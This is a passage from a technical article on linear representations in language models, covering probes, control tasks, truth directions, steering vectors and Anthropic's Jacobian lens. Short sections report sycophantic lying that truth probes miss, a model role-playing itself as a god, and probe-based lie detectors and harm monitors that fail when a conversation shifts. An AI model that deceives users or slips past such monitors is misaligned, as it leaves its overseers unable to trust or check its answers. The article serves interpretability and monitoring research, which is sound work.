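They estimated $W$ from eight examples by measuring how small changes in $s$ affect $o$. Then they used the fitted map to edit the vector for Miles Davis so that the model would predict "guitar". The share of such edits that succeed is the relation's causality score. A high score means the relation is close to linear, but not that it has a single direction, because $W$ can move each musician's vector differently.

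Merullo and colleagues counted how often the two terms of each fact appeared together in the training text. The average count correlated strongly with the causality score ($r = 0.82$), more strongly than the frequency of either term alone. Scores averaged above 0.9 once the terms had appeared together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. They checked the OLMo models throughout training and found that it made little difference whether a relation reached the threshold early or late.

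The relation between stars and their constellations is an exception. OLMo-7B answered 84% of these questions correctly when given examples, but the causality score was 44%, and the star and constellation names had appeared together about 21 times on average. The model could evidently recall many of these facts without a single linear map that worked for all of them.

Merullo and colleagues don't claim that frequency causes linearity. Testing that would require training new models on altered text, which they thought would take too much compute. Frequent facts may also differ from rare ones in other ways, such as how uniformly they are worded. Still, their result is consistent with the missing king-queen pairs. A model can learn how femaleness changes a word's meaning from thousands of other words, but it can't work out from other facts about Arcturus that the star belongs to Boötes.

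### The course of training

Researchers can also follow the directions while they form. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) analyses simplified models in which concepts emerge as principal components of the data's statistics, the directions along which those statistics vary most. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, solve a small case exactly. They consider images with two shapes (square or circle) and two colours (red or blue), and ask whether the difference between a square and a circle is the same vector in both colours. If $s$ and $c$ are $+1$ or $-1$ according to shape and colour, the average activation for each kind of image is

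$$\mu(s, c) = m + s\,p + c\,q + sc\,r$$

The vector $p$ is the part of the shape difference that both colours share, and $r$ is the part that depends on colour. The shape difference is $2(p + r)$ for red images and $2(p - r)$ for blue ones. If $p$ and $r$ are orthogonal, the cosine between these differences is

$$\alpha = \frac{1 - \nu}{1 + \nu}, \qquad \nu = \frac{\|r\|^2}{\|p\|^2}$$

When $\alpha = 1$, shape has one direction that works for both colours.

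For a network with one hidden layer and no activation function, Yang and colleagues prove that training ends with

$$\nu_{\text{end}} = \sqrt{\nu_{\text{input}} \times \nu_{\text{target}}}$$

where the target is the output that the network should produce. If the inputs have $\nu = 0.5$ and the targets have $\nu = 0.02$, training ends with $\nu = 0.1$. The cosine is 0.33 in the inputs, 0.82 in the hidden layer and 0.96 in the targets. Perfect alignment requires that the inputs or the targets already have it. Next-token prediction doesn't guarantee this, because each target is one word drawn from many possible continuations.

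The cosine also depends on the size of the starting weights. When they are very small and the signal in the data outweighs the noise, the cosine rises close to 1, stays there for a long time and then falls to its final value. A direction found in a finished model could therefore weaken with longer training. Small image networks showed some of the predicted patterns. Smaller starting weights gave a higher maximum cosine, and deeper networks ended with better alignment.

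In this theory, activation functions reduce alignment. Yang and colleagues prove that, in very wide networks with ReLU-like functions, applying the function never increases the magnitude of the cosine. They tested this in Google's Gemma 4 by removing the activation function from the last feedforward layer. Alignment improved for all 18 translation concepts they tried, such as English to Spanish. Probe accuracy on new examples stayed the same or improved for 17 of them, by about one percentage point on average.

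The exact solution assumes that the output weights are always optimal for the current activations, but early in real pretraining they aren't. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, examined the language model Pythia-1B after 1,000 training steps. Given "The keys to the cabinet", it assigned a higher probability to "is" than to "are". When they kept the same final activation vector but used the unembedding from the end of training, "are" became more probable. Linear probes could read whether the subject was singular or plural before the model's unembedding expressed it. Yang and colleagues report that the main behaviour of their theory persists when the output weights learn more slowly, so this is only a limited problem for the theory.

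### The theory covers the last layer, and the evidence comes from the middle

The proofs by Jiang and colleagues, like the one by Park and colleagues, cover only the last layer, where the experimental evidence for linearity is relatively weak. In one 28-layer model, for example, linear probes and steering both worked best at layer 15 for properties such as hallucination and sycophancy. Lee and colleagues found that the curved representations in their survey came most often from the last layer.

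Differences in data can't explain this alone, because all layers train on the same text. The solved model of learning doesn't explain it either. In the version with several layers and no activation functions, alignment rises or falls steadily from the inputs to the outputs, so the middle layer wouldn't have the highest value. With three hidden layers and the numbers above, the cosines would be 0.63, 0.82 and 0.91. If the targets were less aligned than the inputs, the cosines would fall with depth instead.

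Part of the mismatch may arise because the proofs and the experiments study different kinds of concepts. In the proofs, a concept is a property of the next token, such as whether it is "king" or "queen". Many experiments study properties of the text so far, such as its sentiment or truthfulness. The model computes its next-token scores from the last vector, so the final layers could discard or reshape information that no longer affects those scores.

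The argument from architecture fits this account better than the other arguments do. Early layers haven't computed the sentiment of a passage, middle layers pass it to many later layers that read it with dot products, and the last layer passes its vector only to the unembedding. But this explanation was fitted to the pattern after the fact, and the convenience of dot products would be equally compatible with linear structure that lasted to the final layer.

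How well steering works also depends on how much computation follows the layer where the vector is added. A vector added in the middle can affect many later layers and, through attention, later tokens, whereas one added at the end can only change the scores for the next token. Better steering in the middle is therefore not in itself evidence that the representation there is more linear. Probes don't have this problem, and they also tend to do best in the middle. Skean and colleagues offer an explanation for why middle layers often provide better embeddings than the last one, but Lee and colleagues point out that it doesn't explain why those embeddings should be more linear.

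## What does a successful linear probe show?

Researchers train a linear probe to predict a property from a trained network's activations, without changing the network. If the probe then predicts the property on examples it wasn't trained on, the activations carry information about that property, or about something else correlated with it in those examples. Most of the difficulty in interpreting probes is telling these two cases apart.

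### Fitting a probe

Suppose researchers want to know whether a language model represents the truth of simple statements, as Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, did. The procedure is:

1. Collect statements with known answers, such as "The city of Paris is in France" (true) and "The city of Chicago is in Canada" (false).
2. Run each statement through the model and save the activation vector at one layer and one position. The full stop at the end is a common choice, because attention can have brought information there from the whole sentence.
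3. Label each vector 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false.
4. Fit a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ to most of the examples.
5. Measure how well the probe does on the rest.
6. Repeat at every layer and compare the results.

For a yes-or-no property, the probe is usually a logistic regression:

$$p(\text{true} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

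The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. With the direction $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and the activation $(2, 1)$ from the earlier example, the reading $w \cdot h$ is 2.0, so an offset of $b = -1$ gives $\sigma(1) = 0.73$. Fitting adjusts $w$ and $b$ to reduce the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. In this example, $-\log p$ is 0.31 if the statement is true and 1.31 if it is false. For a numerical property, such as the year of an event, researchers use $w \cdot h + b$ as the prediction and minimise the squared error.

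Researchers often report the AUROC instead of accuracy. The AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. It is 1 for a perfect probe and 0.5 for a useless one, and a value near 0 means the probe nearly always scores false statements higher than true ones.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, were among the first to apply this method layer by layer. They used probes to predict the category of a photograph from the layers of ResNet-50, an image classification network. The probes were wrong 99% of the time on the input, 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last. The error fell at almost every block, although the network was trained only to get its final output right.

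A linear probe measures how accessible information is. No layer can add information about the photograph that wasn't already in the input, but a layer can make information more accessible, even while losing some of it. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a picture of a lion with a printout of the image file's raw bytes. The bytes contain at least as much information, but only the picture would let someone recognize the lion quickly.

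A linear probe can score well even on an untrained network. Alain and Bengio put probes in a small network for recognising handwritten digits before training it, and the random weights alone reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned anything unless researchers compare it with the score on an untrained copy.

### Why researchers keep the probe linear

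A powerful enough probe could learn the task itself. A large network can learn to recognise lions from the raw pixels of a photograph, but this doesn't show that the pixels represent lions in any interesting sense. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the coordinates, so if it succeeds, the network must already have done most of the computation the task requires. A neuron in the next layer also reads the activations through a weighted sum.

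Not everyone accepts this argument. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a continuing disagreement. Some researchers want the simplest possible probe, while others want the most expressive one because a weak probe underestimates how much information is present. I think the two groups are measuring different things.

An expressive probe estimates how much information the activations hold. A linear probe tests whether a linear function can use that information, which is what the linear representation hypothesis is about.

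A linear probe doesn't have to look for a single direction. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for whole parse trees, which link each word of a sentence to the word it depends on. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "chef" is one link away from "was", while "store" is four links away despite standing right next to it. Their probe is a matrix $B$, fitted so that squared distances between words match the number of links $d(i, j)$:

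$$\|B(h_i - h_j)\|^2 \approx d(i, j)$$

Squaring the distance makes it possible to fit branching trees exactly. Suppose a word has three dependents, with the word placed at the origin and each dependent one unit along its own axis. The squared distance is 1 from the word to each dependent and 2 between any two dependents, which equals the number of edges between them in the tree. No arrangement of points in a flat space gives ordinary distances of 1 and 2 for all these pairs.

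Hewitt and Manning found such matrices for ELMo and BERT, two language models from 2018, but not for simpler baselines. The comparison matters because they fitted $B$ to sentences that people had already parsed, so a good result could have come from the fitting alone. An accompanying article, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, cautions that a probe can show that a model encodes syntax in a way this probe can extract, but that this isn't quite the same as showing that the model has learned syntax.

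### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure how much a probe could learn by itself. Their main example is labelling words with one of 45 parts of speech. In the control task, they draw a random label for each word in the vocabulary and use it wherever that word appears. If "cat" happens to draw the label for adverbs, every "cat" counts as an adverb. Knowledge of grammar is no help here, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. They then define

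$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

For the first layer of ELMo, the results in per cent were:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes scored almost the same on the real labels, but the largest could memorise so well that its score is weak evidence about ELMo. Keeping a probe linear limits memorisation but doesn't prevent it, since even the linear probe got 71% of the random labels right. Linear probes can also be less accurate. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on, nonlinear probes remained the most accurate even after Hewitt and Liang had tuned them for selectivity.

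Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer, and that the probe uses their identity to predict the part of speech. Small differences in accuracy between layers are therefore hard to interpret.

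*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task differs too much from language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it the same label everywhere, so the best strategy is to memorise the labels. Low selectivity also shows only that a probe could have memorised its answers, so the probe may still have used grammar on the real task.

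High selectivity is also easy to overinterpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, takes it as a sign that the representation encodes the property. But random labels test for memorisation and can't detect a different property that correlates with the intended one. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) trained a probe to distinguish mathematics problems from factual questions in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. The probe was 99.75% accurate on the real labels and at chance on random ones. However, a classifier given only which words each prompt contained, without any activations, reached 96%, so the probe may have been relying on little more than vocabulary.

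Researchers can design a control for a shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning lead to the right answer more often, so a probe could score well by detecting their position. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in the other. Position can't explain this margin, but another shortcut might.

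### Black and white, or mine and yours

The Othello experiments mentioned earlier show how much can depend on the choice of labels. Othello is a two-player game played on 64 squares with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. A player who encloses a line of the opponent's discs flips them. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), researchers trained a small transformer on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board, until it could predict which moves were legal.

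They then tested whether the network's activations contained the state of the board. Nonlinear probes classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 26.2% on an untrained network, according to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025). Linear probes did badly, so the network seemed to have a model of the board but to store it nonlinearly.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg changed the labels to "mine" for the player about to move and "yours" for the opponent.

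| Method | Worst layer | Best layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always guess the most common state | 61.8% | 61.8% |
| Linear probe: black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear probe: black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear probe: mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

The network had stored the board linearly all along. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly the same accuracy with the new labels, up to 99.5%.

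Algebra explains why the first linear probes failed. Let $m$ be $+1$ for a disc belonging to the player about to move and $-1$ for an opponent's disc, and let $t$ be $+1$ when black is about to move and $-1$ when white is. A disc is black exactly when $m \times t = 1$. If the network stores $m$ and $t$ along two axes, the black discs lie at $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ and the white ones at $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$. No straight line separates black from white, so telling them apart requires a nonlinear probe, which can compute the product $m \times t$.

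The 75% accuracy is also about what one would expect from a probe that identified every empty square but guessed the colour of every disc, since the board is roughly half empty on average over a game.

In hindsight, "mine" and "yours" are the natural categories because they make the rule for a legal move the same for both players. Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting human preconceptions onto a network, and they give an example where the natural category is unclear even in hindsight. If a network that computes gravity has a neuron whose activity is the square of the distance between two objects, one could say that the neuron represents distance nonlinearly or that it represents squared distance linearly.

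Trying new labels until a probe works is risky, so Nanda and colleagues also checked that adding the new directions to the activations changed the network's predicted moves to match the altered board.

Even here, the probes don't explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which the probes read all 64 squares correctly with the first layer at which the unembedding gave all the legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board. The network can't have derived those predictions from a complete board that became readable only in a later layer. When few empty squares are left, simpler clues may be enough to predict the legal moves.

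### Directions for truth

Truth is harder to probe for because many other properties correlate with it, including the probability of the text. In Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the statement. In the negated versions, the correlation was −0.63, because the model still assigns the highest probability to "France" among countries after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe that detected probability instead of truth would do well on the original statements and badly on the negated ones.

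Marks and Tegmark therefore tested probes on datasets whose topics and sentence structures differed from those used in training. They conclude that sufficiently large models represent the truth of simple factual statements linearly. In LLaMA-2-13B, though, the direction that separated true from false statements of the form "$x$ is larger than $y$" was opposite to the one for "$x$ is smaller than $y$". In the 70B model, both forms shared a direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest that smaller models represent more superficial properties, such as whether two things are closely associated. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated whether or not the sentence contains "not", so this property would match truth in sentences without "not" and reverse it in sentences with "not".

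They also found that the method of fitting affects which direction researchers get. The simplest alternative to logistic regression subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones:

$$w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

Suppose truth adds $+1$ or $-1$ times $(1, 0)$ to the activation, and an unrelated feature adds anything from $-2$ to $+2$ times $(0.6, 0.8)$. If that feature is equally common in true and false statements, it cancels out when we subtract the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. The difference then points along $(1, 0)$, the direction that stores truth. But a probe that uses this direction misclassifies some statements. For example, a false statement with the other feature at $+2$ lies at $(0.2, 1.6)$, so the probe gives a positive reading and labels it true. Logistic regression avoids this mistake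 by using $(0.8, -0.6)$, which is at right angles to the unrelated feature but about 37 degrees away from the truth direction.

A more accurate probe can therefore be a worse guide to where the network stores the property. In Marks and Tegmark's experiments, the two methods were about equally accurate on new datasets, but the direction given by the difference of averages had more effect on the model's answers.

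*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that networks trained to predict text store truth because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A model that distinguishes the two kinds of text will predict the rest of it better. The researchers reproduced the effect in a one-layer transformer, which first memorised individual facts and only later separated true from false along a line.

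### When the data change

Some of the best-known failures of truth probes involve the word "not". Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, examined every layer of Llama-3.1-8B to find where these failures occur. Probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were almost perfect from layer 4 onward, but their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10. This means they almost always scored false negated statements above true ones, as they would if they were detecting whether the city and country belonged together. In the middle layers, probes trained on affirmative statements worked on negated ones too.

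This makes it risky to draw conclusions from a single layer. An earlier study found that truth occupied a plane at layer 12, with one direction that reversed under negation and one that didn't. Poulis and colleagues found that the reversing direction dominates before that layer and the other dominates after it, so the plane may be only a stage in the computation. Probes also became accurate at much later layers for arithmetic and for statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by a list of five.

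*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for different kinds of truth. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds worked on the other four but missed sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them. So when a probe fails on new data, there may still be a more general direction that its training set was too narrow to identify.

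Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, made the training data misleading on purpose. Their probes had to tell whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural. In training, 95% of the singular subjects were simple phrases such as "The grandfather", and 95% of the plural ones contained a relative clause, as in "The grandfathers that the father visits". Then they removed or reversed this pattern in the test data. At layer 10 of GPT-2, the accuracies were:

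| Probe | Same pattern | No pattern | Reversed pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference of averages | 93.3% | 50.0% | 6.0% |
| Logistic regression | 93.2% | 56.6% | 19.2% |
| CARE, shared direction | 99.4% | 90.9% | 84.5% |

A classifier that detected only relative clauses would score 95%, 50% and 5%, so the difference of averages had captured almost nothing about number. An ordinary test on held-out data wouldn't have revealed this, because held-out data usually share the patterns of the training data.

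Karlekar and colleagues' own method, CARE, fits one direction that all contexts share and an extra one for each context $z$, at right angles to the shared direction:

$$p = \sigma(w_0 \cdot h + w_z^{\perp} \cdot h + b)$$

The shared direction $w_0$ can be used alone when the context is unfamiliar. The improvement was smaller for detecting toxic statements about different groups of people. When the test data concentrated on groups that were rare in training, the shared direction was 79.0% accurate in Ministral-3B, compared with 72.6% for logistic regression. In one layer of GPT-2, however, the figures were 61.7% and 61.0%. The method also needs context labels in the training data, so it offers less protection against a misleading pattern that nobody has thought of.

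### When the network's representation changes

A probe can also stop working partway through a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave Google's Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They attached each possible answer in turn and trained a probe to recognise the factual one. If $\phi$ is the probe's reading before it becomes a probability, the margin for a question $q$ is

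$$\phi(q, \text{factual answer}) - \phi(q, \text{other answer})$$

Readings of 2 and −1 give a margin of 3. A negative margin means that the probe prefers the wrong answer.

Lampinen and colleagues first told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should answer accordingly. After a few exchanges, the probe's margins became negative. Perhaps the probe had learned a direction for the answer the model was expected to give, which is normally the factual one. They therefore retrained the probe with correctly labelled opposite-day examples included, so that it had to learn a more stable direction.

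They then replayed two existing conversations to the model. In one, an AI discusses its own consciousness, and in the other, it promotes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The probe still worked on basic science questions, but its readings reversed on questions about the subject of the conversation. The model's answers also changed. Its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to zero, while its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95%.

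Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role and that its underlying knowledge hadn't changed. When they gave it a script in which two AIs argue about whether they are conscious, the readings switched with the speaker. Stories presented as science fiction had much less effect. This behaviour would fit the explanation by Ravfogel and colleagues. If a truth direction forms because it helps a model predict what comes next in a text, it may reflect what counts as true in that text.

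Whichever explanation is right, a lie detector based on this probe would have failed to flag the false answers in the conversations that led the model to give them. Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, and the smallest Gemma model they tried, with 4 billion parameters, showed little change. They also took their readings after the model had answered, so they couldn't test whether the direction had influenced the answer.

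Further training can move a direction too. Nabi compared Qwen3-0.6B with a version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Mathematics questions were perfectly separable from factual ones in both models (AUROC 1.00). But the cosine between the old and new directions, found by subtracting averages, was only 0.45 on average across the layers, or an angle of about 63 degrees.

The perfect score after training was for a newly fitted direction, so it doesn't measure how well the old one would do. The old direction could still separate the two groups, even though its cosine with the new one is 0.45. If the groups' averages were 40 units apart in the new model, they would still be 18 units apart along the old direction, which could be enough if each group were tightly clustered. But the result does show that researchers can't infer from high scores before and after training that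 the direction has stayed the same.

### Readable information that the network may not use

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found only a weak overlap between the features a probe relied on most and those that most affected the model's answers.

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the model uses the information a probe recovers. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a speech model that might store the speaker's identity. If a probe can recover that identity, so could anyone with access to the activations, which is a privacy problem.

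Similarly, a monitor that flags harmful requests has to keep distinguishing them from harmless ones, but nobody needs to know how the model processes either kind. Karlekar and colleagues tried their refusal probes on 400 prompts, half of them harmful, from WildGuard, a safety benchmark they hadn't used in training. In Gemma-2B, CARE's shared direction classified 79.7% of the prompts correctly, compared with 66.5% for the best of the other methods.

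A probe's score on a balanced benchmark can overstate how well it would work as a monitor in practice. Suppose a probe classified 80% of harmful requests and 80% of harmless requests correctly, and 1% of requests were harmful. Out of 10,000 requests, it would correctly flag 80 and wrongly flag 1,980, so only about one in 26 flagged requests would be harmful.

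## What happens when a direction is added, removed or swapped?

To test whether a network uses the information a linear probe has found, researchers change the activation while the network runs and observe the effect on the output. They need a rule for changing the activation and at least one vector to use in that rule.

### Three ways to change an activation

The most common intervention adds a multiple of a steering vector $v$ to the activation $h$:

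$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The strength $\alpha$ has to be large enough to affect the output and small enough to leave the text coherent. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (2024) warned that steering tends to reduce models' overall performance, often by a lot, and that many studies didn't check for this or underestimated it.

To remove a direction, researchers subtract the activation's projection onto it:

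$$h' = h - \frac{v \cdot h}{\|v\|^2}\,v$$

In the two-dimensional example, the activation $(2, 1)$ has a reading of 2.0 along the music direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. Subtracting $2.0 \times (0.6, 0.8)$ gives $(0.8, -0.6)$, whose reading along that direction is zero. The reading along the orthogonal direction $(-0.8, 0.6)$ stays at −1.0. But the network may not produce a reading of zero for texts without music. If such texts had an average reading of 0.5, removing the direction would push the reading below that average.

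A swap exchanges the amounts of two directions in an activation, such as one for "spider" and one for "ant". Let $c_s$ and $c_a$ be the amounts for which $c_s v_s + c_a v_a$ comes closest to $h$. Exchanging them gives

$$h' = h + (c_s - c_a)(v_a - v_s)$$

For example, let $v_s = (1, 0, 0)$, $v_a = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $h = (2.6, 0.8, 5)$. The amounts of $v_s$ and $v_a$ in $h$ are 2 and 1, because $2v_s + v_a = (2.6, 0.8, 0)$. Swapping them changes the activation to $(2.2, 1.6, 5)$, where the first two coordinates come from $v_s + 2v_a$. The third coordinate stays at 5 because both directions are zero there. Measuring the amount of $v_s$ by its dot product with $h$ would have given 2.6 instead of 2, because the two directions are not orthogonal.

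Researchers can also replace a whole activation. In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave language models prompts such as "The capital of Germany is" and replaced the activation at "Germany" with the same model's activation at "France". The answer changed to match in 55% of cases for the median model. When they used an activation from a different model, after rotating and rescaling it, the median was 41%. So replacing the activation at one position often fails to change the answer, perhaps because other positions and layers carry the same information.

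### Finding a vector to use

The simplest way to find a direction for a concept is to average the activations from examples with the concept and subtract the average from examples without it. Marks and Tegmark used this method, called the difference of means, to find a direction for truth. For sentiment, the two sets of examples could be cheerful and gloomy answers to the same questions. For factual recall, Billa (2026) averaged the activations from 56 geography prompts whose answer was "Spanish" and subtracted the average for 508 other prompts in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*. Billa then added the difference to the activations from those 508 prompts and measured how much more probable "Spanish" became.

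The difference contains everything that distinguishes the two sets, so the choice of examples matters a great deal. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved the mathematics of a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, by editing its weights directly, without training it. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, showed that this edit was a form of steering. If someone adds $vs^{\top}$ to a layer's output matrix $W$, then for any neuron activities $a$

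$$(W + vs^{\top})\,a = Wa + (s \cdot a)\,v$$

The layer's new output is its original output plus a multiple of the fixed direction $v$, and the multiple depends on the current activities. Astra had found that the small model often got stuck in loops, and it built $v$ from pairs of short artificial texts, one with repetition and one without. Wang and colleagues found that these pairs worked substantially better than examples from the small model's own output.

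Researchers can also find a vector by gradient descent, without computing averages. They freeze the network's weights, start with some vector $v$, and adjust it in small steps to make the desired text more probable. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained vectors this way for tasks that included negative sentiment. One prompt for that task is a request for a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop, and training favours a negative answer. Hewitt also penalised changing the model's probabilities too much. The solution needn't be unique, as jacob g w, a participant in the MATS research programme, reported in 2024 after finding multiple steering vectors that produced very similar behaviour in one model.

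A sparse autoencoder provides a list of directions, and researchers can raise or lower the amount of one without changing the others.

### The Jacobian lens

A difference of means requires examples of the concept, and someone has to work out what each direction in a dictionary stands for. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) presents the Jacobian lens, a method that gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at every layer.

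The logit lens applies the unembedding to an intermediate activation as though it were the final one. The Jacobian lens first estimates what the remaining layers would do to that activation. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. The entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is how much number $a$ of the final vector changes, per unit, when someone makes a tiny change to number $b$ at layer $l$. Anthropic's researchers averaged these tables over a thousand prompts:

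$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,j}}{\partial h_{l,\,i}}\right], \qquad j \ge i$$

Here $i$ is the position of the change, and $j$ is the same position or any later one, because a concept may not appear in the model's output until later in the text.

Apart from normalisation, the lens scores a token by the dot product of $J_l h$ with the token's unembedding column $u_t$. Since

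$$u_t \cdot (J_l h) = (J_l^{\top} u_t) \cdot h$$

the token's direction at layer $l$ is $v_t = J_l^{\top} u_t$. Suppose that in two dimensions

$$J_l = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad u_{\text{trumpet}} = (1, 0)$$

On average, the later layers then double the component on the second axis and move it to the first, so the direction for "trumpet" at this layer is $(0, 2)$. The logit lens would use $(1, 0)$ and read the wrong axis.

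On a single prompt, the Jacobian also reflects what the model is doing with a concept in that text. Averaging over prompts keeps the general tendency of an activation to make the model say a word, now or later. An older method, the tuned lens, instead trains a linear map at each layer to predict the final output. Anthropic's researchers found that the tuned lens tends to show the answer early and miss the intermediate steps.

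There are more tokens than dimensions, so an activation can be written as many different combinations of these directions. The researchers consider only combinations of a few directions, usually no more than 25, with no negative coefficients. They call the set of these combinations the J-space, which consists of many cones and isn't a flat subspace. At each layer, the nearest point in the J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations.

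### Turning eight legs into six

The main swap experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered 8. The word "spider" isn't in the prompt or the answer, but it ranks high in the Jacobian lens at intermediate layers. When the researchers swapped the "spider" and "ant" directions at every position, the model answered 6.

In another test, the model was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "night". Without intervention, it ended the second line with "coming fight", and "fight" already ranked high in the lens at the start of that line. Swapping "fight" for "light" produced "morning light". The swap also changed the word before the rhyme, which suggests that the model had been using the planned ending to choose the words leading up to it.

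On 50 factual prompts with an unspoken middle step, swapping that step for a random alternative of the same kind produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the middle step (such as "spider") took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answer (such as "8"), by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. The model therefore seems to use "spider" before it has computed "8". This is evidence against a simpler explanation, that the "spider" direction already contains some of the direction for "8" and the swap changes the answer directly.

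A representation that many parts of the network can use should also work across many different questions. The researchers replaced the direction for "France" with the one for "China" in questions about capitals, languages and continents, and did the same for months, animals and number words. The answer changed correctly in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the size of the change. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. Failures were most common where the original concept's direction was only weakly present. This is expected from the swap formula, since a small difference between $c_s$ and $c_a$ produces a small change.

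The researchers also tested how much the J-space's small share of the activation affects the model's answer. For each of 90 two-step prompts, they built a vector for the middle step by subtracting averages, without using the lens. They then split this vector into a part inside the J-space, typically 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in 6% when the researchers also held the relevant J-space coordinates fixed. A part's share of the variance is therefore a poor guide to its influence on the answer. One reason may be that feedforward layers in the middle of the model respond about ten times as strongly to J-space directions as to random ones.

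Other computations barely depend on the J-space. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and a question about it, then swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one only at the question's tokens. The model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language. But when they made the same swap and asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Removing the ten most active J-space directions at each position, across a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but had almost no effect on classifying sentiment. The same information can thus affect one task through a direction and another task in some other way. The title's "global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness that makes a similar distinction, but the researchers take no position on whether models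 have subjective experience.

### What the lens misses

The lens can identify only concepts that have a single token. A concept such as "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words, if it shows up at all. The lens also produces an unordered list, so a reading of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them. Researchers can't make sense of some readings, including most of those from roughly the first third of the layers. They can't tell whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or whether the lens fails there. They also don't know what causes a concept to enter the J-space, or how to predict which tasks will depend on it.

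Anthropic also asked an outside researcher for a public review. The reviewer found the swaps of unspoken middle steps convincing, but considered an alternative explanation in which the direction for "Paris" might be roughly the direction for "France" plus one for "is a capital". The model could then compute both parts at once, with no middle step. The reviewer thought the difference in depth made this unlikely. But in the reviewer's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the answer worked about as well on some prompts as swapping the middle step.

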